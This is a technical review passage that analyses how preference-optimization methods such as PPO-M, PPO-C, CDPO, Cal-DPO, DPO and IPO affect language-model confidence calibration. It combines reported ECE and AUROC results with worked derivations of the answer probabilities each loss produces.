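PPO-M uses preference labels instead of correctness labels, so Leng and colleagues mostly kept response pairs that differed greatly in quality. In one mathematics dataset, they found that responses closer in quality often reached the same answer by different routes, so the loss would have rewarded low confidence in a correct answer.

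The loss does not favour intermediate levels of confidence. Suppose responses of a certain kind are chosen in 70% of their pairs. The expected loss is lowest when σ(R(high) − R(low)) is 0.7, which makes the reward for the high-confidence version 0.85 higher. A language model that only maximizes reward would then always state high confidence in such responses, even though they are chosen only 70% of the time. The KL penalty in RLHF can soften this, but the reward does not make 7 out of 10 the best number to state.

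### PPO-C: adjusting the reward during training

PPO-C keeps the original reward model and changes how PPO uses its scores. It first removes the confidence statement from the response and computes the reward r of what remains. It then adjusts this reward according to the stated confidence s, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

adjusted reward = r + w × (r − average) × (s − 0.5).

The average is a running average of recent rewards, and w is 2 in the main experiments. If the average is 2, an answer with a reward of 1 and a stated confidence of 0.9 gets

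1 + 2 × (1 − 2) × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2.

The same answer with a confidence of 0.1 would get a reward of 1.8. For an above-average answer, the adjustment has the opposite sign, so high confidence raises the reward.

The adjustment is linear in s, so the best confidence to state is always 1 if the answer's expected reward is above average and 0 if it is below. PPO-C is therefore not a proper scoring rule for correctness. It also compares rewards across prompts, although Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between responses to the same prompt. A correct answer could get a below-average reward just because the reward model scores all answers to that question low.

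Choosing the coefficient w also involves a trade-off. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 lowered the ECE of direct answers on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 0.155 to 0.046. But it also lowered the model's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 14.7 to 13.7.

### Effects on ECE and AUROC

Leng and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K when the model reasons step by step:

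| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.257 | 0.523 | 73.9% |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.255 | 0.504 | 74.3% |
| PPO-M | 0.191 | 0.550 | 77.0% |
| PPO-C | 0.155 | 0.558 | 76.4% |

The paper's introduction reports that PPO-M reduces ECE by 6.44 points and raises accuracy by 2.73 points over ordinary PPO on this dataset, but these figures match the comparison with PPO using confidence prompts. Against ordinary PPO, the changes are 6.57 and 3.11 points. If the models were overconfident in every bin, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy. In that case, nearly half of the 6.57-point reduction came from more correct answers, and mean confidence fell only from 0.996 to 0.961.

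Across the 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompting style, PPO-M lowered ECE relative to ordinary PPO in 23, and PPO-C lowered it in all 24. AUROC rose in 13 combinations with PPO-M and 16 with PPO-C, which doesn't support Leng and colleagues' claim that it also improved consistently.

On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, PPO-M reduced the ECE of Mistral-7B's direct answers from 0.097 to 0.011, while AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51. The model was right 88.8% of the time, so it could get almost the same ECE by stating 9 out of 10 for every answer. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Leng and colleagues found that token probabilities favoured 10 for the PPO model and 9 for the PPO-M model. Much of PPO-M's benefit may therefore come from stating lower confidence in general rather than from recognising wrong answers better.

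### CDPO and its difference from Cal-DPO

Leng and colleagues call their DPO version Calibrated DPO, or CDPO. It starts from a model that has already gone through DPO and adds the two PPO-M comparisons to the DPO loss:

CDPO loss = −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) − w log σ(r(y_w, high) − r(y_w, low)) − w log σ(r(y_l, low) − r(y_l, high)).

Here r is the implicit reward, and w is 0.5 for Mistral-7B and 1 for Llama-3-8B. The probability of a response followed by a confidence number is the probability of the response times the probability of the number given the response. In the last two terms the response is the same on both sides, so its probability cancels:

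r(y_w, high) − r(y_w, low) = β log(π(high|y_w) / π_ref(high|y_w)) − β log(π(low|y_w) / π_ref(low|y_w)).

The calibration terms directly train only the confidence number that follows a response. They can also change the probability of the response, because the same weights produce both.

Some of the improvement could come from the additional training data, so Leng and colleagues also continued ordinary DPO on the same chosen and rejected responses. The table shows ECE with step-by-step reasoning. "Professional knowledge" combines exams in accounting, law, medicine and teaching.

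| Dataset | Mistral: DPO | Mistral: more DPO | Mistral: CDPO | Llama: DPO | Llama: more DPO | Llama: CDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.418 | 0.346 | 0.189 | 0.416 | 0.452 | 0.331 |
| SciQ | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.096 | 0.039 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.185 | 0.092 | 0.068 | 0.262 | 0.235 | 0.127 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.325 | 0.217 | 0.176 | 0.519 | 0.493 | 0.365 |
| Object counting | 0.458 | 0.404 | 0.322 | 0.352 | 0.378 | 0.349 |
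| Professional knowledge | 0.495 | 0.368 | 0.292 | 0.429 | 0.431 | 0.335 |

CDPO had a lower ECE than the original DPO model in every row, but for Mistral, further DPO training also produced much of the improvement, and on SciQ it did better than CDPO. The Llama results are stronger evidence for the confidence terms because further DPO training made little difference there. With direct answers, CDPO lowered ECE in 11 of 12 cases; for Mistral on SciQ, ECE rose from 0.085 to 0.097.

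CDPO cut Mistral's ECE by more than half on CommonsenseQA with both prompting styles and on TruthfulQA with direct answers. It cut ECE by only about 40% on professional knowledge, although the paper reports a reduction of more than half on all three.

Unlike PPO-M and PPO-C, CDPO raised AUROC in all 24 combinations. With step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.72 for Mistral and from 0.55 to 0.61 for Llama. Stated confidence therefore distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better, which lowering confidence uniformly could not achieve. But with step-by-step reasoning, Llama's accuracy fell on three of the six datasets, from 57.7% to 52.8% on GSM8K, from 64.8% to 56.7% on object counting and from 48.3% to 46.1% on professional knowledge.

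CDPO and Cal-DPO have similar names, and both add two terms to a DPO loss. Cal-DPO's terms pull the log ratios of the chosen and rejected responses toward fixed targets, whereas each of CDPO's terms compares two confidence numbers that follow the same response. If raters chose a false answer, Cal-DPO would make that answer more likely, and CDPO would make the model state more confidence in it. CDPO sets no target for the level of any implicit reward, so success at one kind of calibration is not evidence of success at the other.

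### Conservative DPO and other uses of the same names

The abbreviation cDPO had already appeared in 2023 for conservative DPO, a version for preference data with wrong labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit the name to Eric Mitchell, one of the authors of DPO. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the loss is

cDPO loss = (1 − ε) × DPO loss for the recorded order + ε × DPO loss for the reverse order.

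For a single label, this loss is lowest at a reward margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 when ε is 0.1, while ordinary DPO has no finite optimum. This loss therefore affects the calibration of preference probabilities, but it has no term for confidence in an answer.

However, conservative DPO doesn't recover the preferences behind the noisy labels. Suppose 90% of raters prefer response A, and 10% of the labels are then flipped at random. A wins in 82% of the recorded comparisons, which is what ordinary DPO would predict at its optimum. Conservative DPO would predict 75.6%, even further from 90%. Chowdhury and colleagues propose a "robust" loss that subtracts the reverse-order term and divides the result by 1 − 2ε, which recovers the 90%.

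Capitalization doesn't reliably distinguish the two methods. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses "cDPO" for the conservative loss, which users select by setting label smoothing between 0 and 0.5. But *C2-DPO* (2025) uses "CDPO" for Mitchell's method, the same abbreviation Leng and colleagues use for theirs.

"Reward calibration" is just as ambiguous. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, use the term for correcting reward models that favour long responses. Their code repository has the same name as that of Leng and colleagues, "Reward-Calibration". Removing a length bias can improve the ranking of responses without changing how much confidence a model states.

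### Direct Confidence Alignment

A method can train verbalized confidence without aiming for confidence calibration. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (Zhang, Mayowa et al., 2025) uses DPO to match a model's verbalized confidence to its internal confidence, the token probability of the answer letter it writes. Each preference pair comes from one response. If the model answers "B" and states 95%, but the token "B" had a probability of 62%, the original response is rejected and a copy stating 62% is chosen, whether or not B is correct. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) instead creates pairs by correcting the stated confidence in each claim according to evidence for or against it.

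A model whose verbalized confidence perfectly matches its token probabilities could still be badly calibrated. If answers with a token probability of 0.95 are correct 60% of the time, a model that states 0.95 as its confidence is overconfident by 35 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is most useful when token probabilities are better calibrated than verbalized confidence.

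Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the two kinds of confidence on four multiple-choice datasets. For Gemma-2-9B, the average gap fell from 9.9 to 5.0 percentage points, and the rank correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.42. But both kinds of confidence were already mostly between 90% and 100%, and the researchers suspect that part of the gain came from a collapse toward high values.

The method failed on the other two models. The average gap grew from 23.0 to 48.9 points for Mistral-7B and from 38.7 to 44.0 for Llama-3.2-3B, and the average rank correlation fell for both. This may be because DPO treats the numbers as text. It raises the probability of "62" relative to "95", but has no term that makes 65 a smaller error than 10.

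### How to tell which calibration a paper means

Four questions usually settle which property a paper calls calibration:

1. What number does the method adjust?
2. What does the method compare that number with?
3. Do labels for correct answers enter the training or the evaluation of that number?
4. Which metric does the paper report for it?

| Question | *Cal-DPO* | *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* | *Direct Confidence Alignment* |
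|---|---|---|---|
| Number adjusted | Implicit reward of a response | Verbalized confidence, through the reward | Verbalized confidence |
| Compared with | A target reward, 1/2 or −1/2, divided by β | Preference labels or reward scores in training, accuracy in evaluation | Token probability of the answer |
| Correctness labels | None for the calibration; benchmarks use them only to measure accuracy | In evaluation only | None for the calibration; used separately to measure accuracy |
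| Metric | Benchmark accuracy and win rates | ECE and AUROC | Gap and rank correlation between two kinds of confidence |
| Sense | Reward-scale calibration | Confidence calibration | Agreement between two kinds of confidence |

The third question is the most useful, but the answer has to be about the number the method adjusts. Xiao and colleagues, for example, use correct answers to score benchmarks but not to check the implicit rewards, which are what their method adjusts. Leng and colleagues train without correctness labels, but they do test confidence calibration, because their expected calibration error (ECE) compares stated confidence with accuracy.

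## What each training objective implies for answer probabilities

SLiC, DPO and Cal-DPO do not compare a model's confidence with its accuracy, but they change the probabilities of its responses, which are often used as its confidence on multiple-choice questions. For a simple enough question, we can calculate exactly which answer probabilities each loss leads to. The calculations below are original and apply the published losses to a case that none of the cited papers works through.

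### A question type with 70% accuracy

In this example, each question has two possible answers, A and B, each one token long. A is correct on 70% of the questions and B on 30%, and nothing in a question indicates which answer is correct. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.70. It therefore answers A with confidence 0.70 and is right 70% of the time, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated.

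Preference labels always favor the correct answer, so A is the chosen response in 70% of the comparisons. Training is ideal, so it finds the probabilities that minimize expected loss over all questions of this type.

These assumptions favor preference optimization, because the raters make no mistakes and the starting model needs no correction. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so supervised training on the correct answers would leave the probability of A at 0.70, and any other value is due to the preference objective.

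The calculations are easiest in odds, the probability of A divided by the probability of B. A probability of 0.70 corresponds to odds of 7/3, and odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1 + o).

### The hinge loss

Let d be the logarithm of the odds of A. SLiC's hinge loss without regularisation is max(0, δ − d) when A is the chosen answer and max(0, δ + d) when B is. The expected loss is

0.7 × max(0, δ − d) + 0.3 × max(0, δ + d).

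As long as d is between −δ and δ, raising it by 0.1 lowers the first term by 0.07 and raises the second by 0.03, so training keeps raising d. Beyond δ, the first term is zero and the second keeps growing, so the loss rises. The loss is lowest at d = δ, where the odds of A are e^δ. With δ at 1, the value Zhao and colleagues used for SLiC-HF, A's probability is 0.73.

The 0.73 is close to 0.70 only by coincidence. If A were correct on 90% of the questions, the weights would be 0.9 and 0.1, but the minimum would still be at δ and A would still get 0.73. The same holds for any accuracy above 50%. With δ at 10, as in the original SLiC experiments, A gets 0.99995 for all of these accuracies.

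Mey and Loog (2019), in *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation*, give a general condition that explains this. A loss on arbitrary scores can serve as a strictly proper scoring rule if a link function connects the scores to probabilities and no score the link function uses is optimal for two different true probabilities. Under logistic loss, every true probability has its own optimal score, its log odds. Under hinge loss, the score δ is optimal for every true probability above one half, so the loss is not strictly proper and no later conversion of its scores can recover the true probability.

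The regulariser in SLiC-HF can restore some of the lost information. It is a log loss on a reference text, so if that text is the correct answer, it pulls the probability of A toward A's accuracy. With δ and the regulariser's weight both at 1, the probability stays at 0.73 when the accuracy is 70%, because the hinge loss has a corner there and the regulariser is too weak to move the minimum. When the accuracy is 90%, the probability rises to 0.80, where the two terms balance. With δ at 10, a regulariser of the same weight has no effect at either accuracy.

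The newer version of the hinge loss replaces log probabilities with log ratios between the trained model and the reference model. It multiplies the odds of A by e^(1/β), whatever the accuracy. A probability of 0.70 for A rises to 0.86 at a β of 1 and to 0.99998 at a β of 0.1. Since every question's log odds rise by the same amount, this version at least keeps the order of the reference model's confidence scores.

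### DPO and IPO

DPO's expected loss is lowest when the predicted preference matches the raters' 70%, which requires a reward margin of log(7/3). The margin is β times the change in the log odds of A, so training multiplies the odds by (7/3)^(1/β). They started at 7/3, so they end at

(7/3) × (7/3)^(1/β) = (7/3)^(1 + 1/β).

At a β of 1, the odds are 49/9 and A gets a probability of 0.845. At a β of 0.1, the odds are about 11,000 and A gets 0.9999. The predicted preference is 70% in both cases, so the model's preference probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but its answers are overconfident by 14 percentage points at a β of 1 and by 30 at a β of 0.1.

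The exponent can be understood as double counting. The reference model already reflects that A is correct 70% of the time, and the preference labels contain the same information. DPO adds this information again as if the labels were independent evidence, once more when β is 1 and ten more times when β is 0.1.

The theory of scoring rules describes the same mistake in another way. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) shows that when a loss on margins corresponds to a proper scoring rule, it does so through one particular link function, and converting its scores with any other link gives inconsistent probabilities. DPO's link applies σ to the reward margin, whereas the answer probability is σ applied to the sum of the margin divided by β and the reference model's log odds.

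*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives a related formula for RLHF. The trained model divides the combined probability of two responses in proportion to each response's share under the reference model multiplied by its share according to the reward, with rewards divided by β. The resulting shares match the raters' preferences when β is 1 and the reference model gives both responses the same probability. In the present case, a reference model that gave A and B 0.50 each would end at exactly 0.70. The paper illustrates a mismatch with people who prefer apples to oranges 70 to 30 and a model that prefers them 90 to 10. By the formula, a reference model that starts at 79 to 21 would produce this result when β is 1.

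Their solution, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for the entropy of the model's responses, a measure of their diversity. The objective becomes

expected value of r(x, y) − log π(y|x),

and its optimum gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r). With a Bradley–Terry reward, A then gets 0.70 whatever the reference model's probability was. This would also calibrate the model's answers, but only because the preference labels in this example follow correctness. With other labels, the answer probabilities would match the raters' tastes instead.

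For IPO, Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, give the exact optimum, in which each response's reference probability grows by a factor of exp(w/β), up to normalisation. Here w is the response's average chance of beating a response drawn from the sampling distribution. If A and B are equally common in that distribution, and a comparison of an answer with itself counts as half a win, w is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The odds of A are then

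(7/3) × e^(0.2/β),

which gives probabilities of 0.74 at a β of 1 and 0.945 at a β of 0.1. IPO is less overconfident than DPO at the same β because it treats a preference of 70% as a difference of only 0.2 in reward, compared with DPO's 0.85. But it still moves a calibrated model away from its accuracy.

### Maximizing expected correctness

It may seem that the problem comes from using preferences as a substitute for correctness. To test this, we can give the model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and keep the KL penalty. The expected rewards are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. By the formula of Rafailov and colleagues for the best policy, the odds of A become

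(7/3) × e^(0.4/β).

A gets 0.78 at a β of 1 and 0.992 at a β of 0.1. Rewarding correctness directly also produces overconfidence.

The reason is that the reward depends on which answer the model gives, and a model that gives A with probability p earns an expected reward of

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

This is linear in p, so without the penalty the best value of p is 1. Apart from sign and a constant, it equals the distance between report and outcome, the standard example of an improper loss. The KL penalty keeps p below 1 by pulling it toward the reference model's probability rather than toward the accuracy. If the reference model is already calibrated, any finite β leaves the trained model overconfident.

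As β approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 1. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes the same limit for reasoning models trained on correctness rewards. It argues that, without a term that rewards entropy, any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. A mixture of several correct responses would also be optimal, since it would earn the same reward, but nothing in the objective favours keeping the mixture.

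This case also tests how much reward-scale calibration helps calibrate confidence. The reward is expected correctness, the best possible choice for this purpose, and the model's implicit reward margin equals the true difference of 0.4 at every β. Yet at β = 0.1, the model's confidence is 29 percentage points too high.

### Cal-DPO

At a β of 0.1, Cal-DPO's target log ratio is 5 for the chosen answer and −5 for the rejected one. Answer A can't reach 5, because its probability starts at 0.70 and can't exceed 1, which limits its log ratio to 0.36.

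The labels also conflict. A's target is 5 on 70% of the questions and −5 on the other 30%, so its average target is 2, and B's is −2. A can't reach 2 either, but B can reach −2 if its probability falls from 0.30 to 0.041, which would leave A with 0.959. The full loss also includes the preference term and the penalty for A's missed target, and it is lowest when A's probability is 0.958.

Cal-DPO is less overconfident than DPO, which gives A 0.9999 at the same β, but the comparison is misleading because the preference term in Xiao and colleagues' Cal-DPO loss has no β. On its own, that term would give A 0.845, as DPO does at a β of 1. The scale term raises this probability to 0.958, so it adds overconfidence at this β.

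At larger values of β, the scale term has the opposite effect. When β is 1, its targets are only 0.5 and −0.5, and the full loss gives A a probability of 0.776. The effect reverses at a β of about 0.34, below which matching the reward scale makes the model more overconfident than the preference term alone would. The Cal-DPO experiments usually use a β of 0.001, at which ideal training would give B a probability of less than 10⁻⁸⁰.

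| Objective | Odds of A after training | Probability of A, β = 1 | Probability of A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on correct answers | 7/3 | 0.700 (no β) | 0.700 (no β) |
| Hinge loss on log probabilities, δ = 1 | e | 0.731 (no β) | 0.731 (no β) |
| Hinge loss on log ratios | (7/3) × e^(1/β) | 0.864 | 0.99998 |
| DPO | (7/3)^(1 + 1/β) | 0.845 | 0.9999 |
| IPO | (7/3) × e^(0.2/β) | 0.740 | 0.945 |
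| Expected correctness with a KL penalty | (7/3) × e^(0.4/β) | 0.777 | 0.992 |
| Cal-DPO | No simple formula | 0.776 | 0.958 |

### Two levels of accuracy

Testing whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones requires more than one type of question. Suppose A is correct 70% of the time on half of the questions and 90% of the time on the other half. The reference model can tell the two halves apart and is calibrated on both.

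| Model | Confidence at 70% accuracy | Confidence at 90% accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Hinge loss on log probabilities, δ = 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.9999 | Above 0.9999 | 0.20 | 0.66 |

Training with the hinge loss gives a lower ECE than DPO, but the resulting confidence scores no longer distinguish between the two kinds of question, and no adjustment of the scores can restore that distinction.

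DPO's error is larger but easy to correct. DPO multiplies the log odds for every question by 1 + 1/β, so temperature scaling with a single temperature of 1 + 1/β reverses the change exactly for both kinds of question. That temperature is 2 when β is 1 and 11 when β is 0.1.

Training on expected correctness leaves an error that a single temperature can't fully remove, because the training adds a different multiple of the log odds at each accuracy. The remaining error is small. At a β of 0.1, a temperature of 5 brings the confidence scores to 0.725 and 0.885.

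Repairing DPO's confidence with a temperature depends on labels that follow correctness. Suppose A is still correct 70% of the time and the reference model still gives it 0.70, but 60% of raters prefer B because it sounds more assured. After ideal DPO training at a β of 0.1, the model answers B with confidence 0.96 and is right 30% of the time. Its preference probabilities again match the raters' preferences exactly. A temperature of 11 lowers its confidence in B to 0.57, still far above its 30% accuracy, and the model still answers most of these questions wrong.

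### An underconfident reference model

In the 70% example, where the reference model is calibrated, DPO has to push the model toward overconfidence in the preferred outputs to predict preferences well. Xie and colleagues make this claim about DPO in general, but raising the probability of the better answer helps calibration when that probability is too low.

Suppose the reference model gives A only 0.60, although A is correct 80% of the time. The odds are 1.5 and should be 4. With expected correctness as the reward, the difference between the answers is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and training leads to odds of

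1.5 × e^(0.6/β).

These odds equal 4 when β = 0.6/log(8/3), or about 0.61, and the trained model is then perfectly calibrated on these questions. At β = 1, the model gives A a probability of 0.73 and is still underconfident. At β = 0.1, it gives A 0.998 and is overconfident. DPO also produces a calibrated model when β is about 1.41.

The right β depends on how underconfident the reference model is, which usually differs between questions. Suppose the reference model also gives A 0.60 on a second group of questions, equal in size to the first, where A is correct 60% of the time. A β of 0.61 calibrates the model on the first group but raises its confidence on the second to 0.675, which is overconfident.

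Across both groups together, training still improves the results, with ECE falling from 0.10 to 0.04 and AUROC rising from 0.50 to 0.62. This is because the labels contain information missing from the reference model's probabilities: A is more likely to be correct in the first group than in the second. Preference optimization can therefore improve both calibration and separation if the labels follow correctness, the reference model is underconfident, and β is not too small, but none of the losses includes a check for these conditions.

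### Calibration without ranking, and ranking without calibration

Xiao and colleagues, in their work on restoring calibration, describe a model that assigns 25% probability to each of four options on every question. Its ECE is zero, but it fails completely by the standard of sequence-likelihood calibration because it never gives a better response a higher likelihood than a worse one.

The hinge loss can also cause underconfidence, although it usually appears in discussions of overconfidence. With δ at 1, a model that has minimized this loss on questions it can always answer gives the correct answer a probability of 0.73 and the wrong one 0.27. The ranking is perfect and the loss is zero, so further training on these questions would not change the probabilities. But the model is right every time, so its confidence is 27 percentage points too low.

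Preference-probability calibration and confidence calibration can be incompatible. In the 70% example, a model's confidence is calibrated if the odds of A are 7/3, but DPO's predicted preference is correct if they are (7/3)^(1 + 1/β). No finite β makes the two equal. The temperature that calibrates the model's confidence also returns its probabilities to those of the reference model. Every implicit reward is then zero, so the predicted preference drops from the correct 70% to 50%.

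The conflict comes from using the same probabilities to predict preferences and to compute confidence. A developer can avoid it by applying the temperature to the trained probabilities only when computing confidence.

### Verbalized confidence

These calculations don't apply to confidence that a model states in words. If the preference pairs contain only answers, such as "A" and "B", no loss compares one stated number with another. Training can still change the probability that the model writes "9 out of 10" after an answer, because the same weights produce all of its text, but the objective doesn't determine the direction of the change. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) reviews RLHF, DPO, IPO, SLiC-HF and some related methods and finds that none has a term that penalizes a gap between reported confidence and the truth.

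Adding stated confidence to the preference pairs lets training target confidence directly, but the labels can easily favor the wrong value. Suppose the model answers A on questions where A is correct 70% of the time, and states a confidence of either 0.7 or 0.9. A natural way to label these pairs is to prefer whichever confidence has the better Brier score on each question. Since 0.9 scores better when A is correct and 0.7 scores better when A is wrong, 0.9 wins 70% of the comparisons.

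DPO therefore favours 0.9. If both numbers are equally likely at the start, the trained model states 0.9 with a probability of 0.70 at a β of 1 and 0.9998 at a β of 0.1. Yet 0.7 has the better average Brier score:

- Stating 0.7: 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21
- Stating 0.9: 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

Each label records only which stated confidence had the better Brier score on a question, not by how much. Overstating confidence improves the score slightly on most questions and worsens it a lot on a few, but the pairs count each result equally. So a loss on these pairs is not a proper scoring rule for the stated confidence, even though the Brier score itself is.

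Using the score as the reward in reinforcement learning avoids this problem. The average reward then favours 0.7 by 0.04, and the model states 0.7 with a probability of 0.60 at a β of 0.1 and 0.98 at a β of 0.01. A small β therefore makes the stated confidence more accurate here, although it made the answer probabilities overconfident. Keeping the pairs also works if they always prefer the number with the better average score over many similar questions, which is 0.7.

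### More options, repeated rounds and long responses

DPO's result for the two-answer example extends to questions with more answers if every preference pair contains the correct answer. Suppose three answers are correct on 60%, 30% and 10% of the questions, and the reference model is calibrated. When raters compare the first two, the first wins twice as often as the second. The Bradley–Terry model then holds exactly, and each trained probability is proportional to the reference probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β. At a β of 1, the trained probabilities are 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 restores the original values. If the data also include pairs of two wrong answers, the Bradley–Terry model no longer fits exactly, and a temperature no longer restores the original values exactly.

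Models can also give probability to text that isn't one of the options, which matters most for Cal-DPO. Suppose the reference model gives A 0.07 and B 0.03, with the rest on other tokens. A's normalised answer probability is still 0.70, but its log ratio can now reach almost 2. At a β of 0.1, A's normalised probability after training is 0.990 instead of 0.958. Cal-DPO's effect on confidence therefore depends partly on the options' total probability before training.

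Likelihood displacement is also possible when the model can output tokens other than A and B. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs a case in which DPO lowers the probability of every response in its data, including the preferred ones, because a model with limited flexibility wrongly extrapolates high rewards to responses outside the data. Confidence normalised over A and B would not reveal this, since it depends only on the ratio of their probabilities.

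Developers often repeat preference training, using the latest model as the new reference model. Each round of DPO multiplies the odds of A by (7/3)^(1/β), as long as raters continue to prefer A 70% of the time. Ten rounds at a β of 1 therefore have the same ideal result as one round at a β of 0.1, which is a probability of 0.9999 for A. Using a high β in each round doesn't limit the total change over many rounds. Chen and colleagues prove that repeated training with IPO can collapse onto extreme solutions or oscillate, depending on the settings, and find similar behaviour in DPO. They also identify settings that keep training stable.

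In practice, training methods such as PPO only approximate these optima, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, and the approximation can affect calibration too. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probabilities of random yes-or-no outcomes, such as the results of biological experiments. PPO produced well-calibrated predictions, but Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, made the models overconfident. The cause was a step that divides the scores by their standard deviation within the group, and removing that step fixed the problem.

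Long responses differ most from the example. A long response has a tiny probability even when the answer it contains is almost certainly right. Two long responses also rarely have probabilities in a ratio as moderate as 7 to 3. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B before RLHF, one response usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, possibly because the two differed in length.

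If the reward depends only on the final answer, the formula for expected correctness still applies to the total probability of all responses that reach A, which is the share of samples that end in A. This total differs from the probability of the token "A" at the end of one written solution, which may be close to 1 because the preceding reasoning already determines the answer. The example does not show how preference optimization changes the total probability.

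## Measured confidence calibration after preference optimization

In the idealised calculations, preference optimization usually makes a calibrated model overconfident. Real training stops early, uses imperfect labels and often starts from a model that is already miscalibrated, so only measurements can show how large the effect is. Few measurements exist for the methods with "calibration" in their names. A brief search found no ECE, Brier score or AUROC for any model trained with Cal-DPO. The SLiC-HF paper reports none of these metrics, and the search did not cover later work on that method. The published ECE values for IPO, ORPO and SimPO don't measure the trained models' own confidence. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from models trained with ordinary DPO or RLHF.

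### ECE for IPO, ORPO and SimPO

Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026), in *TUR-DPO*, compared their own variant of DPO with five other preference optimization methods on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. TUR-DPO breaks each response into a small graph of claims and the support between them, and a verifier estimates the probability that each claim is correct. The method then changes the DPO loss in two ways:

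TUR-DPO loss = −w × log σ(reward margin + γ × difference in bonus).

The bonus rewards accurate and well-structured reasoning, and γ sets its strength. The weight w, between 0.05 and 1, is lower for pairs whose claims are uncertain or whose graphs change when the method extracts them again. In the table, KTO learns from responses labelled good or bad instead of from pairs, and ORPO and SimPO need no reference model.

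| Method | Accuracy on GSM8K | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 52.3% | 0.112 |
| DPO | 58.7% | 0.101 |
| IPO | 58.9% | 0.102 |
| KTO | 58.7% | 0.104 |
| SimPO | 60.1% | 0.106 |
| ORPO | 59.4% | 0.108 |
| TUR-DPO | 62.8% | 0.087 |

All six methods have a lower ECE than the supervised model they started from, and DPO also lowered the Brier score from 0.211 to 0.198. Abas and colleagues compute these metrics from the verifier's probabilities and from the confidence of a language model that judges the responses, so the results measure how well other models can assess the responses. Training could improve them by making responses easier to check, even if the trained model's answer probabilities became more extreme. The results therefore don't necessarily contradict the view that preference optimization harms calibration.

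The differences between the existing methods are also too small to support a ranking, since DPO and ORPO are only 0.007 apart. The values of 0.101 for DPO and 0.087 for TUR-DPO appear both as averages over all tasks and as results for GSM8K alone, which raises further doubt about the reporting.

Most of TUR-DPO's improvement seems to come from its weights. ECE was 0.091 with the weights but no bonus, and 0.105 with the bonus but no weights, which is slightly worse than ordinary DPO. When Abas and colleagues swapped the labels of 30% of the training pairs at random, DPO's ECE rose from 0.101 to 0.162 and its accuracy fell to 42.1%. Shen and colleagues found that label noise had the opposite effect for preference probabilities.

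### Earlier studies and the choice of confidence measure

Studies from 2023 and 2024 measured confidence using the models' own probabilities, and the results depended on which probabilities they used. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) used the probability of the option letter and followed Zephyr, the model family also used in the Cal-DPO experiments, through its training. Zephyr's confidence on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, stayed level during supervised fine-tuning and rose sharply during DPO. *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (Oh and Hwang, 2024) compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. ECE fell after tuning in some cases, such as Llama-3-8B on the humanities questions of MMLU, when the study used the likelihood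 of each option's full text. Calibration worsened for every model and task when it used option letters and a stricter metric that checks the probability of every option.

He and colleagues also ran an experiment to isolate what DPO learns from a pair. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on a trivial task, picking the option that contains a given word, and then tested it on MMLU. When the chosen and rejected responses gave the same option in different formats, such as "(A)" and "It's (A)", calibration on MMLU was close to that of the pretrained model given a few worked examples. When the responses had the same format but gave different options, the model became more overconfident than under any other training scheme they tried. Learning to prefer one option over another on an easy task thus made the model more confident on unrelated, harder questions.

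### Four poorly calibrated models and their repair

In their work on restoring calibration, Xiao and colleagues measured option-letter confidence in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. ECE was 14% to 20% on a mixture of MMLU, medical exam questions and elementary science questions.

These figures don't represent aligned models in general, because Xiao and colleagues chose the four models for their poor calibration. They left out the official Llama-3.1-8B, which showed "decent calibration performance" in their tests. Three of the four were trained with DPO. Xiao and colleagues describe the fourth, Vicuna, as trained with RLHF, but its developers describe only supervised fine-tuning on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. If the developers are right, Vicuna's ECE of 14% cannot result from preference optimization.

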